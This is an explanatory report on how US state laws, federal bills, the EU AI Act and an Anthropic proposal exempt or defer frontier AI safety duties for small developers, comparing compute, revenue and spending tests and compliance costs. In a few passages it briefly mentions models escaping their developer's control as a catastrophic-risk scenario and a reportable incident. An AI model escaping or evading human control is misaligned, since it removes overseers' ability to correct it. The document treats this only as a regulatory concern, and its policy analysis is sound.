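# Exemptions and Compliance Delays for Small Developers under Frontier AI Rules

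## What are frontier AI rules, and how can a law spare small developers?

Frontier AI rules are laws that place safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models, with the aim of preventing catastrophes. They are separate from laws on automated decisions about jobs, housing or credit, which apply regardless of how much computing power went into the system. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the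 control of its developer or user.

Three American states have passed such laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, phases in its duties over 2027 and 2028, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The EU AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models among many other things, and its duties for the companies that supply these models already apply.

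There is no federal equivalent. As of December 2, Congress still had no comprehensive AI legislation, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. She published a summary of the new version on November 19 but no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July bill remains the only complete version.

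Other federal proposals have less to do with developer size. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The Great American AI Act, a broader proposal, has circulated as a discussion draft since June. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the current session ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

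### Weights, compute and open-weight models

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so frontier rules treat the theft of weights as an emergency that must be reported.

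Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that this adjustment takes. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data comes to about 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws and the FRONTIER Act. This figure is a total, but the usual abbreviation, FLOP, is easily mistaken for a speed. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful think-tank comparison of frontier laws, expands the plural as operations "per second", which measures how fast a chip works.

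The FRONTIER Act's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other substantial modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large effort into stages. The wording is less clear about a start-up that fine-tunes another company's very large model with a little compute of its own. It could mean that the start-up inherits the whole total and becomes a frontier developer, or that it has not "trained" a frontier model at all.

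CSIS traces the high American compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Compute is also a practical measure. A developer can estimate it in advance from the chips it has booked and the planned length of the run, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until the model exists. The FRONTIER Act can therefore cover a company that has only begun to train. More compute has also broadly produced more capable models, and it is so expensive that a high threshold leaves out nearly every firm in the economy without officials having to inspect any models.

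A compute threshold is still a stand-in for danger, and the drafters knew this. The bill directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years in light of better algorithms and cheaper hardware, but allows the official only to raise them. The EU starts from a lower compute threshold and lets regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Outside researchers and small companies benefit greatly because they can study and adapt a model they could never have afforded to train. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and a user can train away the safeguards. Timing therefore matters more for open-weight releases than for models that a company runs on its own servers, because a testing duty that takes effect six months after release can do little about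 the copies people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act cites the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a new report on the model.

### The usual duties

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, part of the EU's code of practice and two voluntary schemes. It found a common core: developers write and publish a safety plan, assess the model's risks and take measures to reduce them. In American legislation, this core and the provisions that usually accompany it appear as six duties.

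- Framework: write, publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.
- Transparency report: publish, no later than a model's release, its intended uses, its restrictions and information on any risk assessments.
- Incident report: notify the authorities of a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control, typically within 72 hours.
- Independent audit: pay an outsider with no financial stake in the company to check whether it follows its own framework.
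- Whistleblower protection: give employees a safe channel for raising concerns and do not punish them for using it.
- Truthful statements: do not mislead the public or the authorities about risks or safety practices.

Each law combines these differently. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits, according to the National Law Review, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The advocacy group ARI complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

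The duties also differ in how much work and money they require from a small company. A framework requires people who can design dangerous-capability tests and write procedures around them, and an audit means paying an outside auditor every year. Incident reporting takes little work unless an incident occurs, and avoiding false statements takes almost none. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division. Every frontier developer must issue transparency reports and incident reports, and may not make knowingly false statements in the transparency reports. Only large developers must have a framework and an audit. "Very large" developers must also hire a licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough, which is a harder question than whether the company has followed it.

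### Five forms of relief

A legislature can go easier on small developers in several ways, though public debate often calls them all "exemptions". To see how they differ, suppose a law requires every frontier developer to publish a framework from January 1, 2028, and fines those that do not. Heron, a start-up with 40 employees and $20 million in yearly revenue, has just trained a frontier model. The law treats a developer as small while its yearly revenue is below $100 million, a threshold Heron will cross on July 1, 2029.

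| Form of relief | What Heron owes on January 1, 2028 | When the full framework is due | Can Heron face a fine for having no framework in 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The full framework | January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| Exemption for small developers | Nothing | July 1, 2029; never, if Heron stays small | No |
| Lighter tier for small developers | A short statement of the dangers it tested for | July 1, 2029; never, if Heron stays small | No, but it can for a missing statement |
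| Two-year deferral | Nothing | January 1, 2030, whatever its revenue | No |
| One-year grace period on penalties | The full framework | January 1, 2028 | No; fines begin with breaches in 2029 |
| One-year waiver, if the authority grants it | Nothing, subject to any conditions | January 1, 2029 | Only if it breaks the terms of the waiver |

An exemption lasts as long as the company qualifies for it, while a deferral ends on a set date. Heron would keep an exemption indefinitely if it never grew, but the deferral would end in 2030 even if Heron had shrunk to ten people. A lighter tier falls between full coverage and exemption, though whether a company counts as exempt or in a lighter tier depends partly on whether one considers a single duty or the whole law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer below the size test is exempt from the framework duty but must still report incidents,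 so it is in a lighter tier under the law as a whole.

During a grace period on penalties, Heron breaks the law if it does nothing, but the state does not fine it. This form is the one most easily mistaken for a deferral, during which Heron could do nothing and still comply. A court might still order Heron to publish during a grace period, if the statute allows such orders, and a customer whose contract requires legal compliance might stop doing business with it. Under the EU AI Act as enacted, for example, the duties for suppliers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them for breaches began a year later.

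A waiver, unlike all of these, requires a decision about one named applicant. Two identical start-ups can end up with different obligations because only one applied, or because an official found one more persuasive. With a waiver, but not with an automatic exemption, the authority learns that the company exists and can attach conditions, such as requiring Heron to keep its weights private until the framework is ready.

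Legislation mixes these forms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that outgrows its exemption then gets a deferral of at least 90 days before its framework is due. The bill also requires each large developer to submit summaries of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes and the Under Secretary accepts. Allowing another schedule comes close to a waiver, but it changes only the timing of the duty. Any frontier developer may also delay publishing its transparency report when it supplies a model under confidentiality for security reasons, provided that the Under Secretary receives the report at once.

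### What "small" can mean

Heron is small by revenue and staff, but it uses enough compute to be covered by the rules. Lawmakers can measure company size in at least four ways, and their choice determines which companies get relief.

Compute measures the scale of a model's training and is a poor guide to the size of the firm. A supermarket chain with $30 billion in sales that trains only a modest forecasting model counts as small on this measure and has no obligations under a frontier law. Revenue can also mislead, because a young AI laboratory may have almost none while investors cover its enormous costs. Spending includes those costs, but it can miss a university team that trains a very large model on donated machines. The standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise in European business law includes a limit on employees. Staff numbers are a weak guide to AI development, however,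 because a few dozen engineers can rent as many chips as their backers will pay for.

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, use different tests for size, so a developer can be large under one and small under the other. Illinois classes a frontier developer as large when its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months. A laboratory that has earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would therefore be large under the federal bill but small in Illinois. The reverse would be true of a software company with $600 million in annual revenue that has trained one frontier model and spent $400 million on AI over the same three years.

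Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, presented the spending test as protection for start-ups in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The test does protect start-ups that spend modestly, but one that spends billions on compute loses that protection once its revenue passes a fairly low threshold. This seems intentional, since such a company can build the same models as its larger rivals.

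Both tests also count the finances of affiliates, meaning companies under common control with the developer. A ten-person subsidiary of a large technology company therefore does not qualify as small, even if its own finances are below the limits.

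## Why spare small developers at all?

The usual argument for sparing small developers has four premises. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, so a company pays about the same whatever its size. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's money. Some small companies will therefore stay out of the market or leave it, which protects the incumbents. And the public loses when fewer companies compete. Studies of other industries support the claims about cost fairly well. It is harder to show that frontier duties keep competitors out, and the argument leaves out how much harm those duties would prevent.

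### Why compliance weighs more on small companies

*Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 paper by the law professor Bradford, divides the cost of a regulation into a fixed part and a part that grows with the regulated activity. The fixed part includes working out what a rule requires, which costs the same whoever does it. A company that sells securities has to prepare essentially the same disclosure document for a $1 million offering as for a $100 million one, although its printing costs and filing fees rise with the size of the offering.

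Designing the tests for a frontier AI framework takes roughly as much thought at a company with 40 employees as at one with 4,000, but a company that releases more models has to write more transparency reports.

Take Heron, the invented start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue, and suppose that compliance costs every frontier developer $2 million a year.

| Developer's yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
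|---|---|
| $20 million (Heron) | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% |

As a share of revenue, Heron pays 250 times as much as the largest company. The example overstates the gap, because a company with $5 billion in revenue probably has more models to document and more staff for an auditor to interview. But even if it spent ten times as much as Heron, that would be only 0.4% of its revenue.

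Small companies can partly make up for their lack of scale by buying ready-made products. Bradford mentions ready-made pension plans, which a specialist designs once and sells to many employers. A consultant could sell start-ups a standard framework in the same way, though each start-up would still have to test its own model.

Bradford also cites an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that American companies with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, 60% more than larger companies. He warns that the government's Small Business Administration paid for many such studies, and that companies have a political reason to exaggerate their costs in surveys. Still, most of the studies he reviewed found that compliance costs small companies proportionately more. Chambers and McLaughlin found that industries tended to lose small firms as regulation grew, but they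 found no significant association between that growth and the number of large firms.

### What frontier duties cost

Few estimates of the cost of frontier duties have been published, and most come from organizations with a position on the laws. The most detailed, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis*, came out in December 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It put compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a model that cost $100 million. The analysis covered models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations and used the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under discussion. The Future Society, a nonprofit, called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules.

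A critic of regulation reached a similar figure. *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports what leading language models answered when asked to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their answers suggested 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee, which would cost $214,000 to $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. The estimate predates New York's amendments to the Act, and a developer in Illinois would also have to pay for an annual audit.

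These hours are guesses by software with no records of what companies have spent. An earlier post, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and shows how much such guesses can vary. For a Californian rule on risk assessments, the official estimate was 120 hours in the first year, while Claude and Grok projected 400 to 580 and ChatGPT projected 90 to 250.

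Some estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither is specific to frontier models, and the 17% figure predates the final Act by three years, so they are poor evidence of what a frontier law would cost a start-up.

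Legislative fiscal analyses estimate the government's costs but not the developers'. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that, under the July 2025 version of SB 53, the state's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a commission to oversee frontier companies, proposed in a ballot initiative, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The companies would pay for it, partly through a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their research spending there. If all their revenue came from California, Heron would pay a revenue charge of at most $100,000, and a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay at most $25 million. Because such a charge grows with the company, the fixed-cost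 argument does not apply to it.

The $2 million in the example is therefore somewhat high for the duties these estimates cover, but it could be too low for a company that needs extensive outside testing.

### When an exemption pays

Economists call lighter rules for smaller firms "tiering". *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models regulators who tax harmful activity, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. It shows that when compliance is proportionately cheaper for large firms, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

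Bradford's test is simpler: exempt a class of firms when regulating them costs more than the harm their compliance would avert. He assumes that the rule is worthwhile overall, and that the harm it averts grows with the size of the firm. A very small firm then averts almost no harm but still pays the whole fixed cost, so there must be a size below which the rule does more harm than good. When costs and benefits both rise in a straight line, that size is

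FC / (β − α)

where FC is the fixed cost, β is the harm averted for each unit of size, and α is the added cost of compliance for each unit.

Suppose a duty costs a company $2 million plus 0.2 cents per dollar of revenue, and averts 1.2 cents of harm per dollar of revenue. Before the fixed cost, the net benefit is 1 cent per dollar, so the duty breaks even at $200 million in revenue, and companies below that size should be exempt. Bradford would then lower the cutoff, because exemptions also have costs. Companies must find out whether they qualify, and regulators must check those that claim to. If these costs are high enough, nobody should be exempt. He applies the same test to each tier, so a company too small for an expensive duty may still be large enough for a cheap one.

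This argument is separate from the one about small firms' ability to compete, which Bradford considers secondary. He would regulate a firm whose compliance would avert more harm than it costs, even if the firm then had to close. He counts the loss of its products as a cost but gives no special weight to its survival.

Frontier AI rules aim to reduce a small chance of an enormous loss. A duty's yearly benefit is the reduction in the yearly chance of that loss multiplied by its size. A duty that costs $2 million and guards against a $1 billion harm pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the harm by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.3%. The result depends heavily on the estimates of the duty's cost, the size of the harm and the reduction in risk.

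| Yearly cost of the duty | Size of the harm | Cut in the yearly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 billion | 0.2 percentage points |
| $2 million | $100 billion | 0.002 percentage points |
| $50,000, for incident reporting alone | $1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| $6.8 million, with a risk of closure | $1 billion | 0.68 percentage points |

The last row assumes a one in ten chance that the duty drives the company out of business and the public loses products worth $50 million a year. The expected cost is then 90% of $2 million plus 10% of $50 million, or $6.8 million. The argument about deterring entry belongs in this row, and it can more than triple the reduction in risk that the duty has to achieve. The row doesn't count the offsetting benefit that a company that closes no longer endangers anyone.

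A duty also cannot remove more risk than exists. If Heron has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a $1 billion harm, the $2 million duty fails the test even if it works perfectly. If the chance is 1%, the duty has to remove at least a fifth of that risk to pass. Nobody knows these probabilities with any precision, so the calculation is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for setting a threshold.

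A deferral would spare Heron the recurring costs while it lasted, but would only postpone one-off work such as writing its first framework. The public would lose the whole reduction in risk during that time. A deferral therefore saves the company less, for each month of protection lost, than an exemption it never outgrows.

### Harm that does not shrink with the company

Bradford's result depends on the harm a rule prevents falling towards zero as the firm gets smaller. That is reasonable for a minimum wage, which protects fewer people at a firm with fewer workers. It is much less reasonable for a frontier model, because thieves who steal Heron's weights get the same model however many customers Heron has.

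Part of the danger grows with the business, because more customers mean more chances of misuse. The rest exists once the model has been trained, including the risks of theft and of the model escaping control inside the company. If reducing this second part is worth more than the duty's fixed cost, and the duty is also worthwhile for each additional customer, then no revenue is low enough to justify an exemption. In the earlier example, a $3 million benefit that did not depend on revenue would be enough to bring Heron under the duty.

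Bradford recommends measuring size by whatever increases the benefits of regulation, such as how much pollution a factory discharges. For frontier AI, that is closer to the model's capability than to the developer's sales, which favors basing exemptions on compute rather than revenue. However, some models trained with little compute may also be dangerous.

Without regulation, small companies may also have less reason to be careful than large ones. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, points out that fines and lawsuits work poorly against firms that cannot pay. Heron could not cover $1 billion in damage, and once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, any further damage costs it nothing more. Kaplow notes that this is a standard argument for regulating before harm occurs, yet the firms it applies to most strongly are often exempt.

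Supporters of exemptions can reply that small companies seldom build the most dangerous models. Representative Franklin said that the FRONTIER Act covers only the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. If he is right, a revenue exemption gives up little safety but also helps few companies, because start-ups that never train a frontier model have no duties under frontier rules anyway.

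### Investors' money and engineers' time

The few start-ups that train frontier models have to raise a great deal of money. In early 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimated that training a model with 10^26 operations cost around $100 million. Heron's $20 million in revenue could not have covered that, so its investors paid for it, and they would presumably pay for compliance too. The $2 million is 10% of Heron's revenue but 2% of the cost of the training run.

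Some proposals follow this logic and ignore revenue. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a bill drafted by the policy analyst Ball (2025), would require any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months to publish a safety framework. A company at that threshold spends an average of $333 million a year, so a duty costing $2 million would add about 0.6%. Ball's stated aim was to make the largest developers transparent without burdening small businesses and start-ups, but his test would cover a laboratory with no revenue if it had spent that much.

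Investors will not fund a start-up indefinitely, and it may be nearly out of cash when a duty takes effect. The time compliance takes is a stronger argument for sparing small developers. Franklin argued that smaller innovators should be building technology instead of dealing with red tape. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X contrasts a company with $5 billion in revenue, which can keep a scarce outside assessor on retainer, with a laboratory of 12 engineers that cannot. If only a few organizations can do the assessments, a new company could run out of money while it waits.

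Delay can cost more than paperwork. If Heron spends $60 million a year, a three-month wait before it can release a model uses up $15 million, more than seven times its assumed compliance cost. But this objection applies only to duties that make a developer wait for someone else's decision. A company can write its own transparency report while it prepares a release. The newsletter also acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessors only for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The danger to start-ups would become serious if Congress extended that duty to smaller developers before enough assessors existed.

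### Whether regulation protects the incumbents

The sharpest dispute is about motives. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily satisfy. He also argues that a regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favor smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions for companies below certain levels of revenue or training spending. Both statements appear in Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

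Large companies can in theory profit from costly regulation if it drives out smaller rivals and prices then rise by more than the survivors' own compliance costs. The evidence from other industries is limited, and Bradford found it mixed. An exemption makes this outcome less likely because it spares the smallest rivals the cost, so Amodei's reply answers much of Sacks's charge. The reply is less convincing for a company that has outgrown the exemption but remains far behind the leaders.

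Regulation is also unlikely to be the main reason frontier AI has so few competitors. Before the European duties for general-purpose models or California's SB 53 applied, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers worldwide that appeared to have trained models with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Amodei blames the cost of compute for concentrating economic power. A start-up that can raise $100 million for a training run will rarely abandon it over another $2 million. Kahn compares AI with San Francisco's restaurants, which are heavily regulated but number more than 3,000. The comparison shows that rules and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory.

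Some people also doubt that the public needs more small competitors. *In Praise of Big Business* (2012), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that large firms pay more, are more productive and do more research, so the government should not favor firms based on size. This argument is about general prosperity and doesn't address Sacks's concern that frontier AI is too powerful to centralize. However, more frontier developers do mean more sets of weights to protect.

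Exemptions can also distort competition. A company just below the threshold avoids a cost that a slightly larger rival has to pay, which may tempt it to stay small. The temptation depends on where the threshold is. A $2 million duty that begins at $500 million in revenue costs a company 0.4% of its revenue, too little to make it turn customers away. At $50 million it would cost 4%. In Kaplow's model, exemptions can also shift harmful activity to exempt firms, and the best exemption may be none at all, however expensive compliance is. One reason is that compliance costs make firms produce less, which itself reduces harm. His model ties harm to each unit of output, so it fits pollution better than a rare catastrophe.

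Safety advocates have largely accepted that the heaviest duties should fall on large companies. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, urged Californian legislators in August to support the bill and said its transparency requirements applied to the largest developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that legislators had since narrowed the bill to address opposition, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits. Anthropic and a coalition of safety, labor and civil society groups supported the bill, while several trade associations still opposed it or asked for further changes. Neither the committee's analysis nor the earlier fiscal analysis includes an estimate of what a developer with $100 million in revenue would have had to pay.

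## Which developers do American laws and bills exempt?

A developer that has never begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, or under the FRONTIER Act. A small developer above that threshold has a few light duties or, under some proposals, none. The state laws measure size by revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if both its revenue and its spending are high, while a proposal from Anthropic requires only one of them, so the same company can be large under one test and exempt under another.

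### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any source, and spending does not count. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing would not count as large. A retailer with $30 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer if it started training a frontier model.

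A small frontier developer in California still has some duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or punish employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. Only large developers must publish a framework, include their risk assessments in the release report and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

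SB 53 also sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large developers. A small frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing that fine. Employees can still sue it, but otherwise it is closer to exempt than its duties suggest.

New York's RAISE Act originally based its exemption on spending instead. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. It imposed duties only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models, with no lighter set of duties for other developers.

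A dollar limit on compute covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper. In early 2025, 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, so a model trained with twice that much compute would cost about $200 million and fall under the Act. If the price halved, the same model would cost $100 million and be exempt, despite being just as dangerous.

The original Act could also cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a more capable one, which can reproduce much of that model's ability with far less compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute used to train it cost more than $5 million, though its developer still had to meet the $100 million test to be covered. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause.

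The 2026 amendment replaced New York's spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also made the rest of the Act similar to SB 53, including the distinction between frontier developers and large frontier developers.

New York's original Act did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research, and the amended Act keeps an exclusion for such research. The exclusion matters more under a revenue test, because few universities would spend $100 million on training compute, but one with a teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year from patients, tuition and grants. SB 53 has no such exclusion, so a private university with that much revenue would be a large developer in California if it trained a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier developer does not exclude universities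 either, but few would meet its spending test.

Illinois's SB 315 also uses the $500 million revenue test. Apart from its audits, it has the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* (2026). The newsletter does not consider the law particularly burdensome, because it applies only to the very largest developers and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But both companies are far larger than one that has just passed $500 million in revenue, so their endorsements are weak evidence of how burdensome the law would be for a company of that size.

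### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Trahan is rewriting, has the same compute threshold as the state laws but two size thresholds above it. Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill would require more of large developers than California does.

| Duty | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
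|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when releasing a model | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| No false statements | Every frontier developer, on catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer, in its transparency reports |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers |
| Regular summaries of risk from internal use | Large developers | Large developers |
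| Annual independent audit | Nobody | Large developers |
| Registration with the government, for a fee | Nobody | Large developers |
| Ongoing assessment by a licensed organization | Nobody | Very large developers |

The FRONTIER Act lets small frontier developers disclose less than large ones. A developer's transparency report must include the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A small developer without one can therefore publish a complete report that contains nothing about catastrophic risk.

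The report is also due only when the developer makes the model available to outsiders for purposes other than development or evaluation, so a small laboratory that keeps its model in-house doesn't have to publish anything. It must still report incidents, but it doesn't have to register, so the Under Secretary may not know that it exists. Large developers must register and name their main owners, and may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration.

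The bill gives its lighter tier stronger enforcement than SB 53 does. Any frontier developer that breaks the transparency or incident rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation.

The limits for large developers ($50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending) and very large ones ($5 billion and $10 billion) are 36-month totals, so the yearly averages are a third of these amounts.

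| Tier | Average yearly revenue | Average yearly AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $16.7 million | At least $333 million |
| Very large | More than $1.67 billion | At least $3.33 billion |

The Canary Institute, in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

Because the 36-month period moves forward each month, a developer's status changes slowly. Suppose a laboratory spends enough to be large, and its revenue jumps to $40 million a year after three years at $10 million. Its 36-month revenue starts at $30 million and rises by $2.5 million a month, so it passes $50 million only after nine months. Leaving the tier can take longer. A company that has spent $800 million a year has 36-month spending of $2.4 billion. If it stopped spending but kept its revenue, it would remain large for almost two years. California looks only at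 the previous calendar year, so one weak year is enough to release a company from the heavier duties.

The definition of spending applies regardless of accounting treatment, so a company that buys $600 million worth of chips for training cannot spread the cost over several years to stay below the $1 billion threshold. The definition covers development, training, modification, security and evaluation, but does not list the cost of running finished models for customers. A company could therefore have a very large computing bill and still fall below the threshold if most of that computing served its users.

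### A partly closed loophole

The spending test is a response to an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act from June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definitions are largely similar to those in the state laws, except that the draft also requires a minimum revenue for a developer to count as a frontier developer. Another post from the Canary Institute, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* (2026), puts that minimum at $50 million in the previous year, and at $500 million for a large frontier developer. It also notes that almost every company is currently either large or not covered, which leaves the lighter tier nearly empty.

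A laboratory with no revenue therefore had no duties under that draft, whatever it trained. The Canary Institute calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the FRONTIER Act for closing the loophole, because the lowest tier no longer has a minimum revenue and the spending test covers laboratories that earn little but spend a great deal.

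The fix is only partial, because such a laboratory enters the lowest tier but counts as large only if it passes both the revenue and spending tests. One that spends $5 billion over three years and earns $40 million needs no framework, audit or registration. If it also keeps its model in-house, its main duty is to report incidents. The public may therefore learn less about a company like Safe Superintelligence than the Canary Institute expects. However, the Institute proposes extending registration to the lowest tier, which would at least let the government know which companies are training frontier models.

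### "And" versus "or"

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, with recommendations mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and meet at least one of two financial tests: yearly AI revenue above $500 million, or yearly spending on AI research and development above $1 billion. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but its revenue and spending thresholds are much higher than those for the Act's large tier.

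The word between the two financial tests matters as much as the numbers. With "and", a company escapes if either figure is low. With "or", it escapes only if both are. For a developer whose yearly revenue R and AI spending S stay constant, in millions of dollars, the two tests are:

- FRONTIER Act, large tier: R > 16.7 and S ≥ 333
- Anthropic's framework: R > 500 or S > 1,000

Neither the FRONTIER Act's size test nor Anthropic's is stricter for every company. The FRONTIER Act's test covers a company with $100 million in revenue and $500 million in spending, while Anthropic's does not. Only Anthropic's test covers a company with no revenue and $2 billion in spending, or one that earns $600 million from AI but spends only $200 million on developing it. Both tests cover the biggest companies.

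Anthropic's revenue test counts only revenue from AI, while those in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act count all revenue. A bank that earns billions from lending and trains one large model in-house would exceed California's revenue threshold but not Anthropic's, although it could still exceed Anthropic's spending threshold.

Developers below Anthropic's size threshold would have no duties. Those above it would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a safety framework, report on their overall risks every six months, engage an independent evaluator and maintain a security program. A developer whose AI revenue grows past $500 million would take on all these duties at once, whereas the FRONTIER Act's tiers add duties in stages.

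In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the case for basing frontier laws on a company's scale alone, so that they cover large developers instead of particular models. A system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as well as on training. A training compute threshold can also quickly become outdated. Ball's 2025 bill, with its $1 billion spending test, follows this approach.

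### The tests compared

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, appears to apply to developers of any size. It would require them to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, which mentions no revenue or spending threshold.

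The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported in October that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted a competing bill on catastrophic risks, but did not report which developers the bill would cover.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size test for the full or heavier duties | Duties for smaller developers above the compute threshold |
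|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Light |
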